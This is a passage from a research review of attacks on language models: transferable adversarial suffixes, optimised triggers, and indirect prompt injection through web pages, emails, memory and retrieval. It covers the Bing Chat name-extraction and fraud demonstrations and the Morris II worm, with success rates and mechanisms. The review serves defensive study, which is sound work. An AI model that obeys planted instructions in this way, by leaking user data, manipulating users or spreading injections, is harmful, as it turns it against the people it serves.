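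The triggers also transferred between classifiers. Those found on the LSTM lowered the accuracy of BERT, a small transformer, by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Those found on BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points, respectively. Triggers also transferred between LSTMs trained on two different collections of film reviews, lowering accuracy by 18 to 34 points. All of these classifiers had learned the same task from the same or similar data, so shared artefacts, like those behind the SNLI triggers of 2019, could explain the transfer. A chatbot and the model an attacker uses as a substitute for it may have much less in common.

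### Suffixes for chatbots, and the claim that they transfer

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method of Wallace and colleagues to find jailbreaks for chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Its search algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a fixed-length string to the end of a harmful request and uses similar gradient-guided swaps to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Zou and colleagues ran the search on small open models and reported that the resulting suffixes also worked on other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to which they had only black-box access.

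Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how far triggers transfer between models. They took three groups of source models that had worked well for Zou and colleagues, optimised three triggers on each group using 25 harmful requests, and tried the triggers on 13 open models. They reported the increase in attack success rate, which is the share of requests a model answers harmfully with the trigger minus the share it answers harmfully without it. If they hadn't subtracted the second share, a useless trigger could have appeared to succeed about a third of the time on Koala-7B, which answered 32 percent of requests from the same collection harmfully with no trigger.

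Transfer was inconsistent. Some triggers worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but they did especially badly on six models whose developers had used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. For three of the six (Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and a version of Starling-7B), the average increase was zero. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. Their results therefore support the original observation for some targets, but not the general claim that these suffixes work across models.

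Meade and colleagues also searched directly on the preference-trained models, and the resulting triggers didn't transfer reliably either, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama2. This is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because some of the triggers didn't work even on the model used to find them. Triggers found on the 13-billion-parameter version raised the success rate on that same model by an average of only 4 points, and two of the three got no harmful replies at all. Each search stopped after 24 hours, so the researchers could not rule out that a longer or better one would have found triggers that worked.

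Triggers generalised much better across requests. Four of the models had been fine-tuned for safety on examples of good replies, including refusals, without preference optimisation. On these models, triggers found with 25 requests worked even better on 25 new requests from the same collection, and they carried over to different subjects such as hate speech. Meade and colleagues had trained one of the four to imitate the replies of Llama2-7B-Chat. Although this model answered an average of only 0.2 percent of requests harmfully across five test sets without a trigger, the search found effective triggers within its first few steps.

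### What predicts transfer

Subhash and colleagues found that the racist trigger for GPT-2 worked unchanged on the language model OPT-350M. They also observed transfer among several models that use the same tokenization method. Their geometric explanation, that GPT-2 processes a nonsense trigger much as it would a meaningful sentence, suggests one reason why triggers might transfer. If a second model represents the same tokens similarly, it should also continue them similarly.

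Subhash and colleagues did not test whether the two findings are connected. They measured the trigger's position only in the smallest GPT-2, so their work does not show whether it also lies near the same sentences in OPT-350M. They also tried three ways of reducing the number of dimensions and presented the one that gave the most useful picture, which makes a favorable result more likely. However, the pattern held across many settings, including up to 250 retained dimensions and four measures of distance. They called transfer an open problem.

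A much larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), also looks for an answer in the model's internal numbers, but measures a direction instead of a neighbourhood. The researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer, for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Subtracting the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones gives the refusal direction, v. Earlier work had found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. If a is the activation for a request and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix, the suffix push is

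a · v − a′ · v

As an example with invented numbers, let v be (2, 0), a be (3, 2) and a′ be (1, 4). The dot product of a and v is 6 and that of a′ and v is 2, so the push is 4. The suffix has moved the request a long way from refusal. The second coordinate has also risen from 2 to 4, a shift of 2 units orthogonal to v, which Ball and colleagues measured too.

Researchers used GCG to generate 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for. On all four models, suffixes that pushed the model's activations further from the refusal direction succeeded more often. In an analysis that combined several predictors, an increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. The push was the strongest predictor on every model except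 Vicuna, where the strongest was how far the request itself pointed in the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests predicted very little.

These results concern transfer across inputs. Ball and colleagues analysed transfer across models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes found on Qwen did on Llama 3.2, and the push again predicted which ones worked. No result was statistically significant for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, probably because so few attacks succeeded.

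This correlation could be a by-product of successful attacks, so Ball and colleagues changed the search to favor a large push and tested the new suffixes on Llama 3.2. The best setting raised successes from 552 to 855 in 40,000 attempts, or from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it supports a causal role for the push. It is unclear whether the finding extends to prompt injection. A planted request to forward an email may look harmless, and if the model has no tendency to refuse it, a suffix has little refusal to suppress.

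### Triggers that make a model follow nearby text

Jailbreak suffixes assume that the attacker also writes the request, whereas an indirect injection has to make the model treat a piece of outside data as an instruction. Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, built a search for this purpose. They separate the payload, which is the instruction the attacker wants carried out, from the execution trigger, the tokens around it that make the model carry it out. Handwritten triggers usually tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Pasquini and colleagues let a version of GCG choose the tokens by maximising

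E [ P( G(a) | S(g ← t(a)) ) ]

Here a is the payload, and t(a) is the payload with trigger tokens on both sides. The program inserts t(a) at a random point in a harmless text g, and S is the application's prompt with that text inside it. G(a) is the reply the model would give to the payload alone. Suppose S contains an instruction to translate a travel article, and a is an instruction to list five rivers. The search favors tokens that make the list of rivers a more probable reply to S.

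The average E runs over many payloads, application prompts and surrounding texts, drawn from about 50,000 instructions and a million possible prompts. This averaging favors a trigger that works across inputs, and the random insertion point helps it work at different positions. The formula does not reward success on a second model.

Pasquini and colleagues made one 20-token trigger for each of four open-weight models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat3.5. They tested each on 100 new combinations of prompt and payload. On average, the attacks succeeded on 91 percent of combinations, at least twice the rate of the best of twelve handwritten triggers on each model. A language model judged an attack successful if the reply carried out the payload, even if it also did the original task. The attacks changed only what the models wrote, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent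 would call a tool.

Many applications split a long web page into chunks and give the model only those closest in meaning to the user's question. A chunk boundary can cut a planted passage in two, or the passage can make its chunk seem irrelevant. Pasquini and colleagues therefore excluded line breaks from the passage, because programs often split text there, and favored tokens that barely changed the measured meaning of the surrounding text. In simulations with 500-character chunks, the planted passage reached the model whole about 80 percent of the time.

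That figure is only the survival rate, and a passage that survives can still fail. If the two stages were independent, the overall success rate would be about 73 percent (80 percent of 91 percent), but this test stopped at retrieval and did not measure it. The attacker also has to surround the passage with text on a subject that users will ask about.

Pasquini and colleagues report that triggers developed from a handwritten one transferred better to models without white-box access than those developed from random tokens, although they worked slightly less well on the model used in the search. They also handwrote a trigger based on patterns in the optimised ones, and it was about five times as successful as earlier handwritten triggers on a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. The search could therefore help an attacker against a closed model even when the exact triggers it produced did not transfer.

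### One trigger on a web page

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, attacked a browser agent that used Llama-3.1-8B. The agent received each page as an accessibility tree, a simplified text version of the page's code that lists its links, buttons and fields. The researchers chose five real websites and an action for each, such as clicking an advertisement or closing the tab. In one case, the action was to decline to play chess for the user, which the site's owner might well want.

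Each site had one trigger, optimised over 25 different user goals and tested on 200. The agent took the attacker's chosen action for at least 83 percent of the goals on every site. In most failures, the agent either took the one obvious action for the user's request, such as clicking a particular logo, or began to explain its reasoning, as its prompt suggested, and never produced the target command.

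This test changed the user's goal but not the website, so the result shows that the trigger works across different goals on a fixed site. Johnson and colleagues also optimised a single trigger over eight login pages to make the agent send the user's login details to an outsider. The attack worked fully on seven of those eight pages, but on only three of eleven new ones. On six of the eleven, the agent gave away at least the username or the password. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that changing the page matters more than changing the request. The scenario also favours the attacker, because it assumes a malicious browser extension that adds the trigger to each login page. An extension with that much access could probably record the password without the agent's help.

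Johnson and colleagues tried the triggers for individual websites on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, without success. Their strongest results therefore apply to an attacker who knows the model and the page but not what the user will ask.

### Robust models or weak searches

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared token searches with attacks written by language models, using simulated agents with tools for email, banking, travel and team messaging. Each of the 80 test cases paired a user's task with an attacker's goal, and a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. For the token search, they put 15 GCG tokens on either side of the attacker's instruction. The other method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), needs only black-box access. One language model writes several injections, another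 scores the agent's responses, and the first revises the most promising attempts.

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG triggers optimised over many tasks succeeded in 24.1 percent of attempts, and equivalent TAP injections succeeded in 45.2 percent. Hofer and colleagues then tested the GCG triggers on seven other models, using 20 pairs and only triggers that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

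| Model | Trigger made for one task | Trigger made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Model size alone cannot explain these differences. Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the model used in the search, but the triggers worked on it in about a quarter to a third of attempts. The same triggers failed almost completely on most models from other companies. Meade and colleagues had found no reliable transfer even within the Llama2 family, but many of their triggers barely worked on the model used to find them. Hofer and colleagues discarded such triggers before testing transfer. An attacker could do the same by testing triggers on a copy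 of the open model.

A low success rate can mean that a model resists attacks or that the search for attacks was poor. For Qwen3-4B, a poor search explains much of the low rate, because TAP found nearly twice as many successful attacks on the same model. Gradients did not seem to help the search. On two of the four groups of tasks, a version of GCG that proposed random tokens succeeded in about 33 percent of attempts, compared with 25 percent for the version guided by gradients. In the small rerun of the 2019 sentiment experiment, random search also did almost as well as gradient-guided search on positive sentences.

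There is real evidence that GPT-5, which Hofer and colleagues chose as the frontier model at the time, is more resistant. They ran TAP directly against it with the same attacking model, and 4.7 percent of attempts succeeded, about a tenth of the rate on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details before acting, which stopped the attack. Even so, at least one of four separate searches succeeded for 30 percent of the pairs. The GCG result is weaker evidence of GPT-5's robustness, because without its weights Hofer and colleagues could test only triggers made for smaller models.

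*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, cites Hofer and colleagues as showing that optimisation-based methods are less effective on larger and newer models. That claim is broader than their tests, which ran GCG only on models with 4 billion parameters. A direct search on a large, recent open model would be a better test. Hofer and colleagues' results also don't rule out better transfer. They used only one source model for the transfer test, and they cite two 2026 papers that report attacks transferring to closed models, one using gradient-free search and the other reinforcement learning.

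Kurakin and colleagues also provide evidence that a failed token search does not prove a model safe. They had groups of language-model agents write injections and share notes on what worked. More capable agents succeeded more often against every model they attacked, including models that had seemed robust in earlier public tests. The agents had to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's request, often a harmless one, so a success shows that the model followed planted text but not that it would follow instructions to do serious harm.

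Hofer and colleagues found that injections in readable language worked best. Imitating an urgent message from an administrator was often enough against Qwen3-4B. Such messages usually failed against GPT-5, and the attacks that succeeded looked like parts of the expected document, such as the payment details on a bill. TAP took about 2.4 hours to find one injection for many tasks, compared with 21.9 hours for GCG, so an attacker facing an unknown model would have little reason to start with optimised tokens.

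## Demonstrations on applications: instructions planted in retrieved content

In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues attacked language-model applications with instructions written in ordinary English, instead of searching for trigger tokens. They planted the instructions in the web pages, emails, stored notes and code that an application reads on a user's behalf. Wallace and colleagues had only imagined an attacker who edits a web page. By 2023 such an attacker could do much more, because models followed instructions and could call tools.

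### Retrieved text as a program

Greshake and colleagues claim that when an application processes retrieved text, it may in effect run an attacker's program. In conventional computer security, this is called arbitrary code execution, where an attacker gets the victim's machine to run chosen commands with the victim's permissions. Opening a document should never cause this, because the machine keeps the document's text separate from the commands it executes. A language-model application has no such separation, so a sentence on a web page can affect which tool the application calls and what it sends to that tool.

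In one demonstration, which used a mock application, planted text told GPT-4 to fetch new instructions from the attacker's web address before handling each request. When the user asked for a summary of the page they had open, the model first went to that address and found an order to talk like a pirate. It then read the user's page about birds and summarised it in pirate dialect. The attacker could have replaced the order at any time without changing the planted text.

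The comparison with arbitrary code execution is inexact, because a model may ignore or misread an instruction, while a processor executes every valid one. Planted text also can't make an application do more than its tools allow, so an assistant that can't send email can't forward messages.

### Delivery routes and threats

Greshake and colleagues list four ways to deliver an injection, including passive, active and user-driven delivery. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves text where an application is likely to find it, such as a web page promoted to the top of the search results, a code library or a document in a company's files. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text to the victim, for instance in an email that an assistant or spam filter will process. In user-driven delivery, the attacker tricks people into entering the text themselves, for example by adding it to a snippet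 they copy, or by writing it in a language they can't read and promising an entertaining answer.

The fourth category, hidden injections, disguises text that arrives by one of the other routes. In one test, the researchers put a short comment, invisible to a normal reader, in the middle of a Wikipedia article about Einstein. The comment made a mock search application look up a code word, and the search result contained the main instruction. In another test, they planted a block of encoded text with a brief order to decode it. Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, decoded the text and followed the instructions inside.

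They also sort the possible harms into six threats, adapted from earlier classifications of cyberattacks.

| Threat | What the attacker wants | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Personal data | Bing Chat tried to learn a user's real name |
| Fraud | Passwords or money | Bing Chat announced a gift-card win and asked the user to log in through a link |
| Intrusion | Remote or lasting control | A mock application fetched new orders from a server, and another reloaded them from memory |
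| Malware | Harmful links or self-spreading text | Bing Chat promoted a link, and a mock email assistant forwarded the injection |
| Manipulated content | Distorted answers | Bing Chat denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize |
| Availability | A slow or useless application | Bing Chat performed long hidden tasks before each answer and often timed out |

The demonstrations in the right-hand column used either Bing Chat or applications that the researchers had built. Bing Chat could search the web and write to the user, so the harm there consisted of misleading text, wasted time and bad searches. Only the researchers' applications sent email, stored notes or fetched instructions from a server.

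### Three test beds

The mock applications were chat programs with some of the following tools: web search, a viewer for the user's current page, a way to fetch a web address, email, an address book and a simple memory. Greshake and colleagues built versions on two OpenAI models. For text-davinci-003, they used LangChain, a library for connecting models to tools, and a prompt that made the model alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. GPT-4 needed only a list of the tools and how to call them. Every tool returned content the researchers had prepared, and none could reach a real website or mailbox. They set the temperature to 0, so the model nearly always chose its most probable next token.

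According to the captions in the paper's appendix, the mock application delivered the planted emails and memories to GPT-4 as system messages, which weakens the GPT-4 results. OpenAI's chat format attaches a role to each message, and developers use the system role for their own standing instructions. In terms of the triple (s, u, d), text that belonged in d arrived with the marker for s. GPT-4 may therefore have followed the instructions in the stranger's email because the application presented them as the developer's. A hurried developer in early 2023 might have built a product the same way, so the attack is plausible, but it doesn't test whether GPT-4 would follow instructions in text marked as outside data. However, the attacks worked even though the developer's prompt told GPT-4 to avoid prompt injections.

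Bing Chat, the second test bed, was a finished product that ran on a version of GPT-4. The researchers couldn't see its instructions, its filters or how it assembled its context. From a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page the user was viewing. The researchers opened HTML files stored on their own computer, with the injections in comments, which a browser doesn't display. Using local files let them attack the real product without publishing anything that other people's searches might retrieve. Some injections had headings that imitated messages from the developer, but the researchers didn't control how Bing Chat labeled the page.

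The third was GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's Codex model to suggest the next lines of code. Copilot gathers snippets from files the programmer has recently opened, so the researchers hid injections in the comments of one file and checked whether Copilot's suggestions in another file changed.

### A name, an email and a memory

In the attack on a user's privacy, the planted text told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without arousing suspicion, then get the user to click a link containing the name. Greshake and colleagues suggest that a government could use such an attack to identify journalists or whistle-blowers. In the session they describe, one of them played the user and asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and line of work. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked what topics they covered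 and whether they wrote under a pen name. The user later shared an article and a name. Bing Chat thanked them by name and offered a link to a supposedly exclusive online community. The link's address ended with a scrambled copy of the name. When the user asked what the link was, Bing Chat urged them to click it.

Bing Chat asked about work and invented a community without being told to do either in the planted text. Greshake and colleagues conclude that an attacker may need only to state a goal, because the model can work out the conversation. That conclusion holds for the persuasion, but the version of the text in their appendix explains how to build the link and disguise it. We also can't tell from this session whether the trick would fool anyone, since the "user" knew about the attack and supplied the answers it needed.

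The email demonstration used a mock assistant on GPT-4. When the user asked it to check for new mail, the email tool returned a message addressed to the user's digital assistant. The sender falsely claimed to have the user's permission to instruct the assistant, and asked it to send everyone in the address book a party invitation containing the same instructions. The assistant requested the list of contacts, received three names, and called the email tool once for each. Two of the three were the user and the original sender, so only one recipient was new.

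The assistant then told the user exactly what it had done, which an attacker would not have wanted. The published transcript ends there, before a second assistant reads the forwarded message, so it shows that an assistant could pass an injection on but not that the injection would keep spreading.

For the memory demonstration, the researchers started with an assistant already compromised by an injection. The assistant saved a note saying that the last conversation had been about birds, along with an order to always use a pirate accent. The researchers deleted the session and began a new one, in which the assistant behaved normally. When they asked it to read the last conversation from memory, the note entered the context and the accent returned. The accent is harmless, but an attacker could have stored a different order. In this design, the user had to ask for the old note before the order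 took effect again, a step that would be unnecessary in a product that loads its memories automatically.

### The weak result on Copilot, and three general findings

The injections were much less effective against Copilot. Opening the infected file could change Copilot's suggestions in a small test program, but Greshake and colleagues found the attack very sensitive to context and significantly less effective in larger applications. They couldn't fully explain this because Copilot's rules for choosing snippets were secret. In larger programs, the injection may have been left out of the context, or it may have been included but had less influence among the other code. Codex also only continued code, while GPT-4 in Bing Chat held a conversation, so an instruction in a comment may have had fewer ways to affect Codex's output.

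The researchers report three general findings from the other test beds. The most basic is that text injected through outside data can steer the model. The best evidence comes from Bing Chat, because the planted text reached a commercial product through the product's own page reader. Some of these tests also included a comparison. When the researchers planted text telling Bing Chat to deny Einstein's Nobel Prize, it gave a false summary of an article that it summarised correctly in a session without the injection. The cause is still uncertain, because the researchers note that the earlier conversation, by then full of the model's own false statements, may have contributed.

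They also found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but followed the same kind of text when it retrieved it from a page. A separate output filter deleted answers that plainly broke the rules, sometimes halfway through, but the model was still playing its assigned role when the user asked another question. Microsoft had evidently screened what users typed but not what the model retrieved. Microsoft could have since corrected this flaw, so the finding may have become outdated sooner than the others.

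Finally, the effect lasted through the session in most cases, as one would expect from an application that keeps earlier text in the context. If the user didn't give a name at first, Bing Chat could ask again later. A user could also open one malicious page, move on to an unrelated question, and still get answers shaped by the attacker.

### What an existence proof can and cannot support

Greshake and colleagues give no attack success rates. They describe their observations as qualitative and say a rate would be hard to define for conversations, because the result depends on what the user asks, how the model replies and whether the deception stays convincing over several turns. They report that instructions to stop Bing Chat from searching "often succeeded, although not consistently", but don't say how many times they tried. Most of the other results are screenshots of single sessions.

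The researchers did not place any injection on the public web, which was the responsible choice but left the retrieval step untested, as in the 2019 SQuAD experiment. They cite anecdotes of people who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal pages. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which handles a company's email and documents. Other researchers later found the EchoLeak flaw in that product. Bing Chat was a black box that Microsoft kept changing, and the researchers concede that nobody can be sure of reproducing the sessions exactly.

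They respond to doubts about reliability by saying that the injections were easy to write and often worked on the first attempt. They left the spelling mistakes in to show how little care the texts needed. This is useful evidence that the injections take little effort, but much weaker evidence that they are reliable, because "often" could cover a wide range of success rates and a draft that works once may fail the next time.

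A small calculation gives an idea of the gap. Suppose an injection works in every one of n independent trials. Any true success rate below

0.05^(1/n)

would produce such a perfect run less than 5 percent of the time, so we can reasonably rule those rates out. With one trial, the limit is 5 percent. With five it is 55 percent, and with 20 it is 86 percent. A single successful session therefore fits almost any rate, from one in twenty upwards. The calculation also assumes that the researchers published every trial, whereas a collection of demonstrations naturally favors the ones that worked. Repeating the mock experiments unchanged would not have helped much, because at temperature 0 the model would have given nearly the same output each time. The researchers would have had to vary the users' requests or the planted texts.

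A single successful attack disproves the claim that an application never takes instructions from a web page, and the Bing Chat sessions disprove it for Bing Chat. They also show that a filter on the chat box doesn't protect the component that reads web pages. Other developers therefore have a reason to check every input channel before connecting it to a tool that spends money or sends messages. But a handful of successes isn't enough to determine how likely an attack is on an ordinary day, whether one model is safer than another, or whether a defence has reduced the danger. The paper discusses several possible defences, including filters for retrieved text, but doesn't test them.

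### Morris II, an email that copies itself

Greshake and colleagues predicted that injections could act as computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested the prediction on a chain of email assistants in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. Their attack worked, and they named it Morris II after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2024), in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, called it "a natural extension of prompt injection".

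The targets were assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before such an assistant drafts a reply, it searches the user's stored emails, picks the k messages closest in meaning to the new one, and adds them to the context. The attack takes several steps:

1. The attacker emails a first user, whose assistant stores the message.
2. A second person writes to the first user about something else.
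3. The assistant retrieves the attacker's message as background for its reply.
4. The planted text makes the model copy the text into the reply and add private details from the other retrieved emails.
5. The second person's assistant stores the reply, and the process can start again from there.

In a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues express the requirement for copying as

G(pre₁ + j + r + m + suf₁) → pre₂ + j + r + m + p + suf₂

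G is the model, and the plus signs join pieces of text. The attacker writes j, a jailbreak meant to make the model obey; r, an order to copy the text; and m, an order to do something harmful. p is the harmful result, such as a list of phone numbers, and the remaining pieces are harmless text before and after. Because j, r and m appear on both sides of the arrow, the output of one assistant contains everything needed to attack the next. The forwarded invitation in the 2023 demonstration had the same property in a simpler form.

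The first version of the experiment used 50 real emails from one researcher's account. The team removed each of the 25 received emails in turn, added the planted message to the store, and asked the assistant to answer the removed email. They repeated this for ten values of k. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini Pro, grouped by the number of emails in the context.

| Emails in the context | How often the assistant retrieved the planted email | How often the model copied it and leaked data |
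|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% |

The two columns move in opposite directions as the context grows. With a small context, the planted email is rarely retrieved, but the model obeys it when it is. A large context nearly always includes the email, but the model often fails to reproduce the text exactly, as Cohen and colleagues required for a success. The worm did best in the middle range, where it spread once in every two to five emails. The samples are small, though. With 25 emails for each value of k, a retrieval rate of 5 to 10 percent means one or two emails, and the perfect score beside it may be based on little more than that. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of figures for GPT-4 with the largest contexts.

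For the revised version, a larger study, Cohen and colleagues took 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails are a standard research dataset, and added the planted message to each person's store. With 20 emails in the context, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash retrieved the message, copied it and leaked data about 20 percent of the time, whether replying to an email or expanding a draft. The researchers conclude that the worm would reach a new client about once every five emails.

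That rate depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. An assistant that picked 20 emails out of 100 at random would include the planted one 20 percent of the time, so chance retrieval and nearly perfect copying would produce about the same result. The researchers' test of different openings supports this reading. When the assistant retrieved 70 percent of the stored emails, it found a planted email that opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron 77.1 percent of the time, only a little better than chance. It found one that opened with friendly greetings 19.5 percent of the time, far worse than chance. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, chance retrieval of 20 would include the planted email 0.2 percent of the time. An attacker could improve on that by writing about a subject the victim often discusses, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

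Cohen and colleagues' stronger result is that planted text can survive repeated copying. They simulated 50 chains of 20 assistants, each receiving the text the previous one had produced. Through the eleventh step, Gemini 1.5 Flash copied the text and leaked data more than 90 percent of the time. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 percent, depending on context size. In a comparison of four models with ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100 percent for the whole chain, and Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped to 64 percent. These chains assume that each assistant retrieves the planted email, so they test only whether the text survives copying. The 2023 demonstration did not show this because it ended after one step.

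The attack is a clumsy way to steal data, because the private details go to whoever receives the next email and nothing returns to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe its purpose as embarrassing the users. Some of the details are also false. In a separate test in which the worm collected email addresses, 26 percent of those it listed did not appear in the ten emails provided, and the share rose to 37 percent with 100 emails. The copied instructions and stolen details are also visible in the draft, so a person who reads it before sending would probably notice them.

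The paper nevertheless calls the worm "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the term means only that the recipient doesn't have to click on anything. The attack still depends on an application that automatically stores, retrieves and processes the message. The same analysis treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one observed on public email systems. The worm's creators deliberately kept it away from real products and ran it on a simple client based on a public tutorial, which pasted the retrieved emails into the prompt and asked the model to remember them. The conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each client infects 20 others within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one in five, that would take about 100 emails per client, so any estimate in days depends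 heavily on how much mail people send.

Later worms use files as carriers, much as the 2023 demonstration used a memory. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of multi-stage injections, describes AgentHopper, which spreads among coding assistants through git repositories, where programmers store and share code. The worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) moves between different production agent frameworks through files that the agents save and later reload. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a full chain, from infection to lasting control to several further hops, in a production-scale system of agents. The agents accept the planted instructions as legitimate updates from their peers. Together these papers suggest that the original prediction was right about what is possible.

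### Triggers and injections compared

A universal adversarial trigger and a handwritten injection both let an outsider affect a model's output by adding text to its input, but they differ in nearly every other way.

| | Trigger of 2019 | Injection of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A few optimised tokens, often meaningless | Ordinary sentences |
| What it exploits | Correlations learned from training data | The model's ability to follow instructions |
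| Access to the model | Weights and gradients for the search, none to reuse the result | None, only a way to place text in an input channel |
| Skill and cost | Programming and computing time | Writing a paragraph |
| Effect | An output fixed in advance | A goal that the model pursues as the conversation develops |
| Evidence | Success rates over many inputs | Individual sessions without rates |

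Triggers and planted instructions exploit different properties of a model, which affects how a developer could respond. Better training data could weaken the correlation that made "nobody" a trigger for models trained on SNLI, and would also make those models more accurate. Bing Chat followed planted instructions because its makers had trained the underlying model to follow instructions. Cleaning the data would not remove that ability, and without it the model would not work as an assistant. Conversely, an LSTM that classifies film reviews is vulnerable to triggers but cannot follow planted instructions.

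An easier attack is open to more people. Greshake and colleagues argue that injection needs less technical skill, money and knowledge of the model than other attacks on machine learning, and that this gives criminals a practical reason to use it. Their own first drafts are fair evidence that it takes less skill, but weaker evidence that it takes less money, because the researchers didn't have to get a page to the top of a search engine or send thousands of emails to find one vulnerable assistant.

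Some attacks combine optimisation with indirect delivery. Pasquini and colleagues optimised tokens to surround a planted instruction. In the first version of the Morris II paper, Cohen and colleagues built a second worm from an image. Their mock email client used LLaVA, an open model that processes images and text, to classify each message as spam, a message to answer or a message to forward, and then acted on the classification. With white-box access, the researchers used gradients to alter the picture in a drone maker's sales email, by amounts too small to see, so that LLaVA was more likely to output the client's code for "forward". LLaVA had classified the original email as spam, but it classified the altered one as a message to forward and also chose the recipients.

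This picture worked like a trigger, although it was delivered as an injection. The researchers optimised it for one email and one set of questions, so it was not universal, and they didn't report whether it would work beside a different message. When they tried to make LLaVA produce a passage of up to 64 tokens from each of ten altered pictures, the success rate was lower for longer passages.

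## Theory: why a model gives no guarantee that data stays data

Greshake and colleagues showed that planted text could control Bing Chat, but no demonstration can show whether better training would prevent such attacks. The way language models compute their output suggests that training can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions but cannot guarantee that it never will.

### One function of one sequence

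A model computes one function of the whole context, whatever the sources of its parts. In each layer, a step called attention updates the numbers at a position by adding up contributions from that position and earlier ones. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum in two for any position that affects the model's next action:

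h = Σ_{j in T} aⱼ W hⱼ + Σ_{j in U} aⱼ W hⱼ

T is the set of trusted positions and U is the set of untrusted ones. hⱼ is the numbers at position j in the layer below, aⱼ is the weight that position receives, and W is a table of learned numbers, the same in the sum over T and the sum over U. Suppose the system prompt contributes (2, 0) and a stranger's email contributes (−1, 3). The next layer receives only their total, (1, 3), which a different prompt and email could also have produced. The developer can't force the sum over U to zero, because the assistant couldn't summarise emails if its output didn't depend on them.

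Role markers are the tokens that label each part of the context. Even if an application stops outsiders from inserting them, the model may identify roles by other cues. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activations which markers surrounded a piece of web text. They put the same text inside every kind of marker, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probes assigned an average probability of 85 percent to the reasoning role. The average was still 85 percent when the whole conversation was inside the markers for a user's message.

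The probes also helped predict whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 percent when the probes measured the least confusion about the text's role to 70 percent when they measured the most. This correlation doesn't prove that the confusion causes the failures, but a separate test with jailbreaks supports that explanation. When Ye and colleagues reworded the attacker's text to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

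Training on a finite number of texts therefore gives a model a tendency to follow the right part of the context. An attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways, such as in another language or with meaningless tokens added. Correct behavior on the texts that developers have tried doesn't guarantee correct behavior on the rest.

A model without a guarantee can still be reliable in practice. If 10,000 randomly chosen injections all fail, the developer can reasonably rule out a success rate above 0.03 percent for injections of that kind. Such a model could be good enough for many jobs. But the test provides little evidence about how the model would fare against an attacker who searches for the rare text that works, so it would be a poor basis for giving the model control of a bank account.

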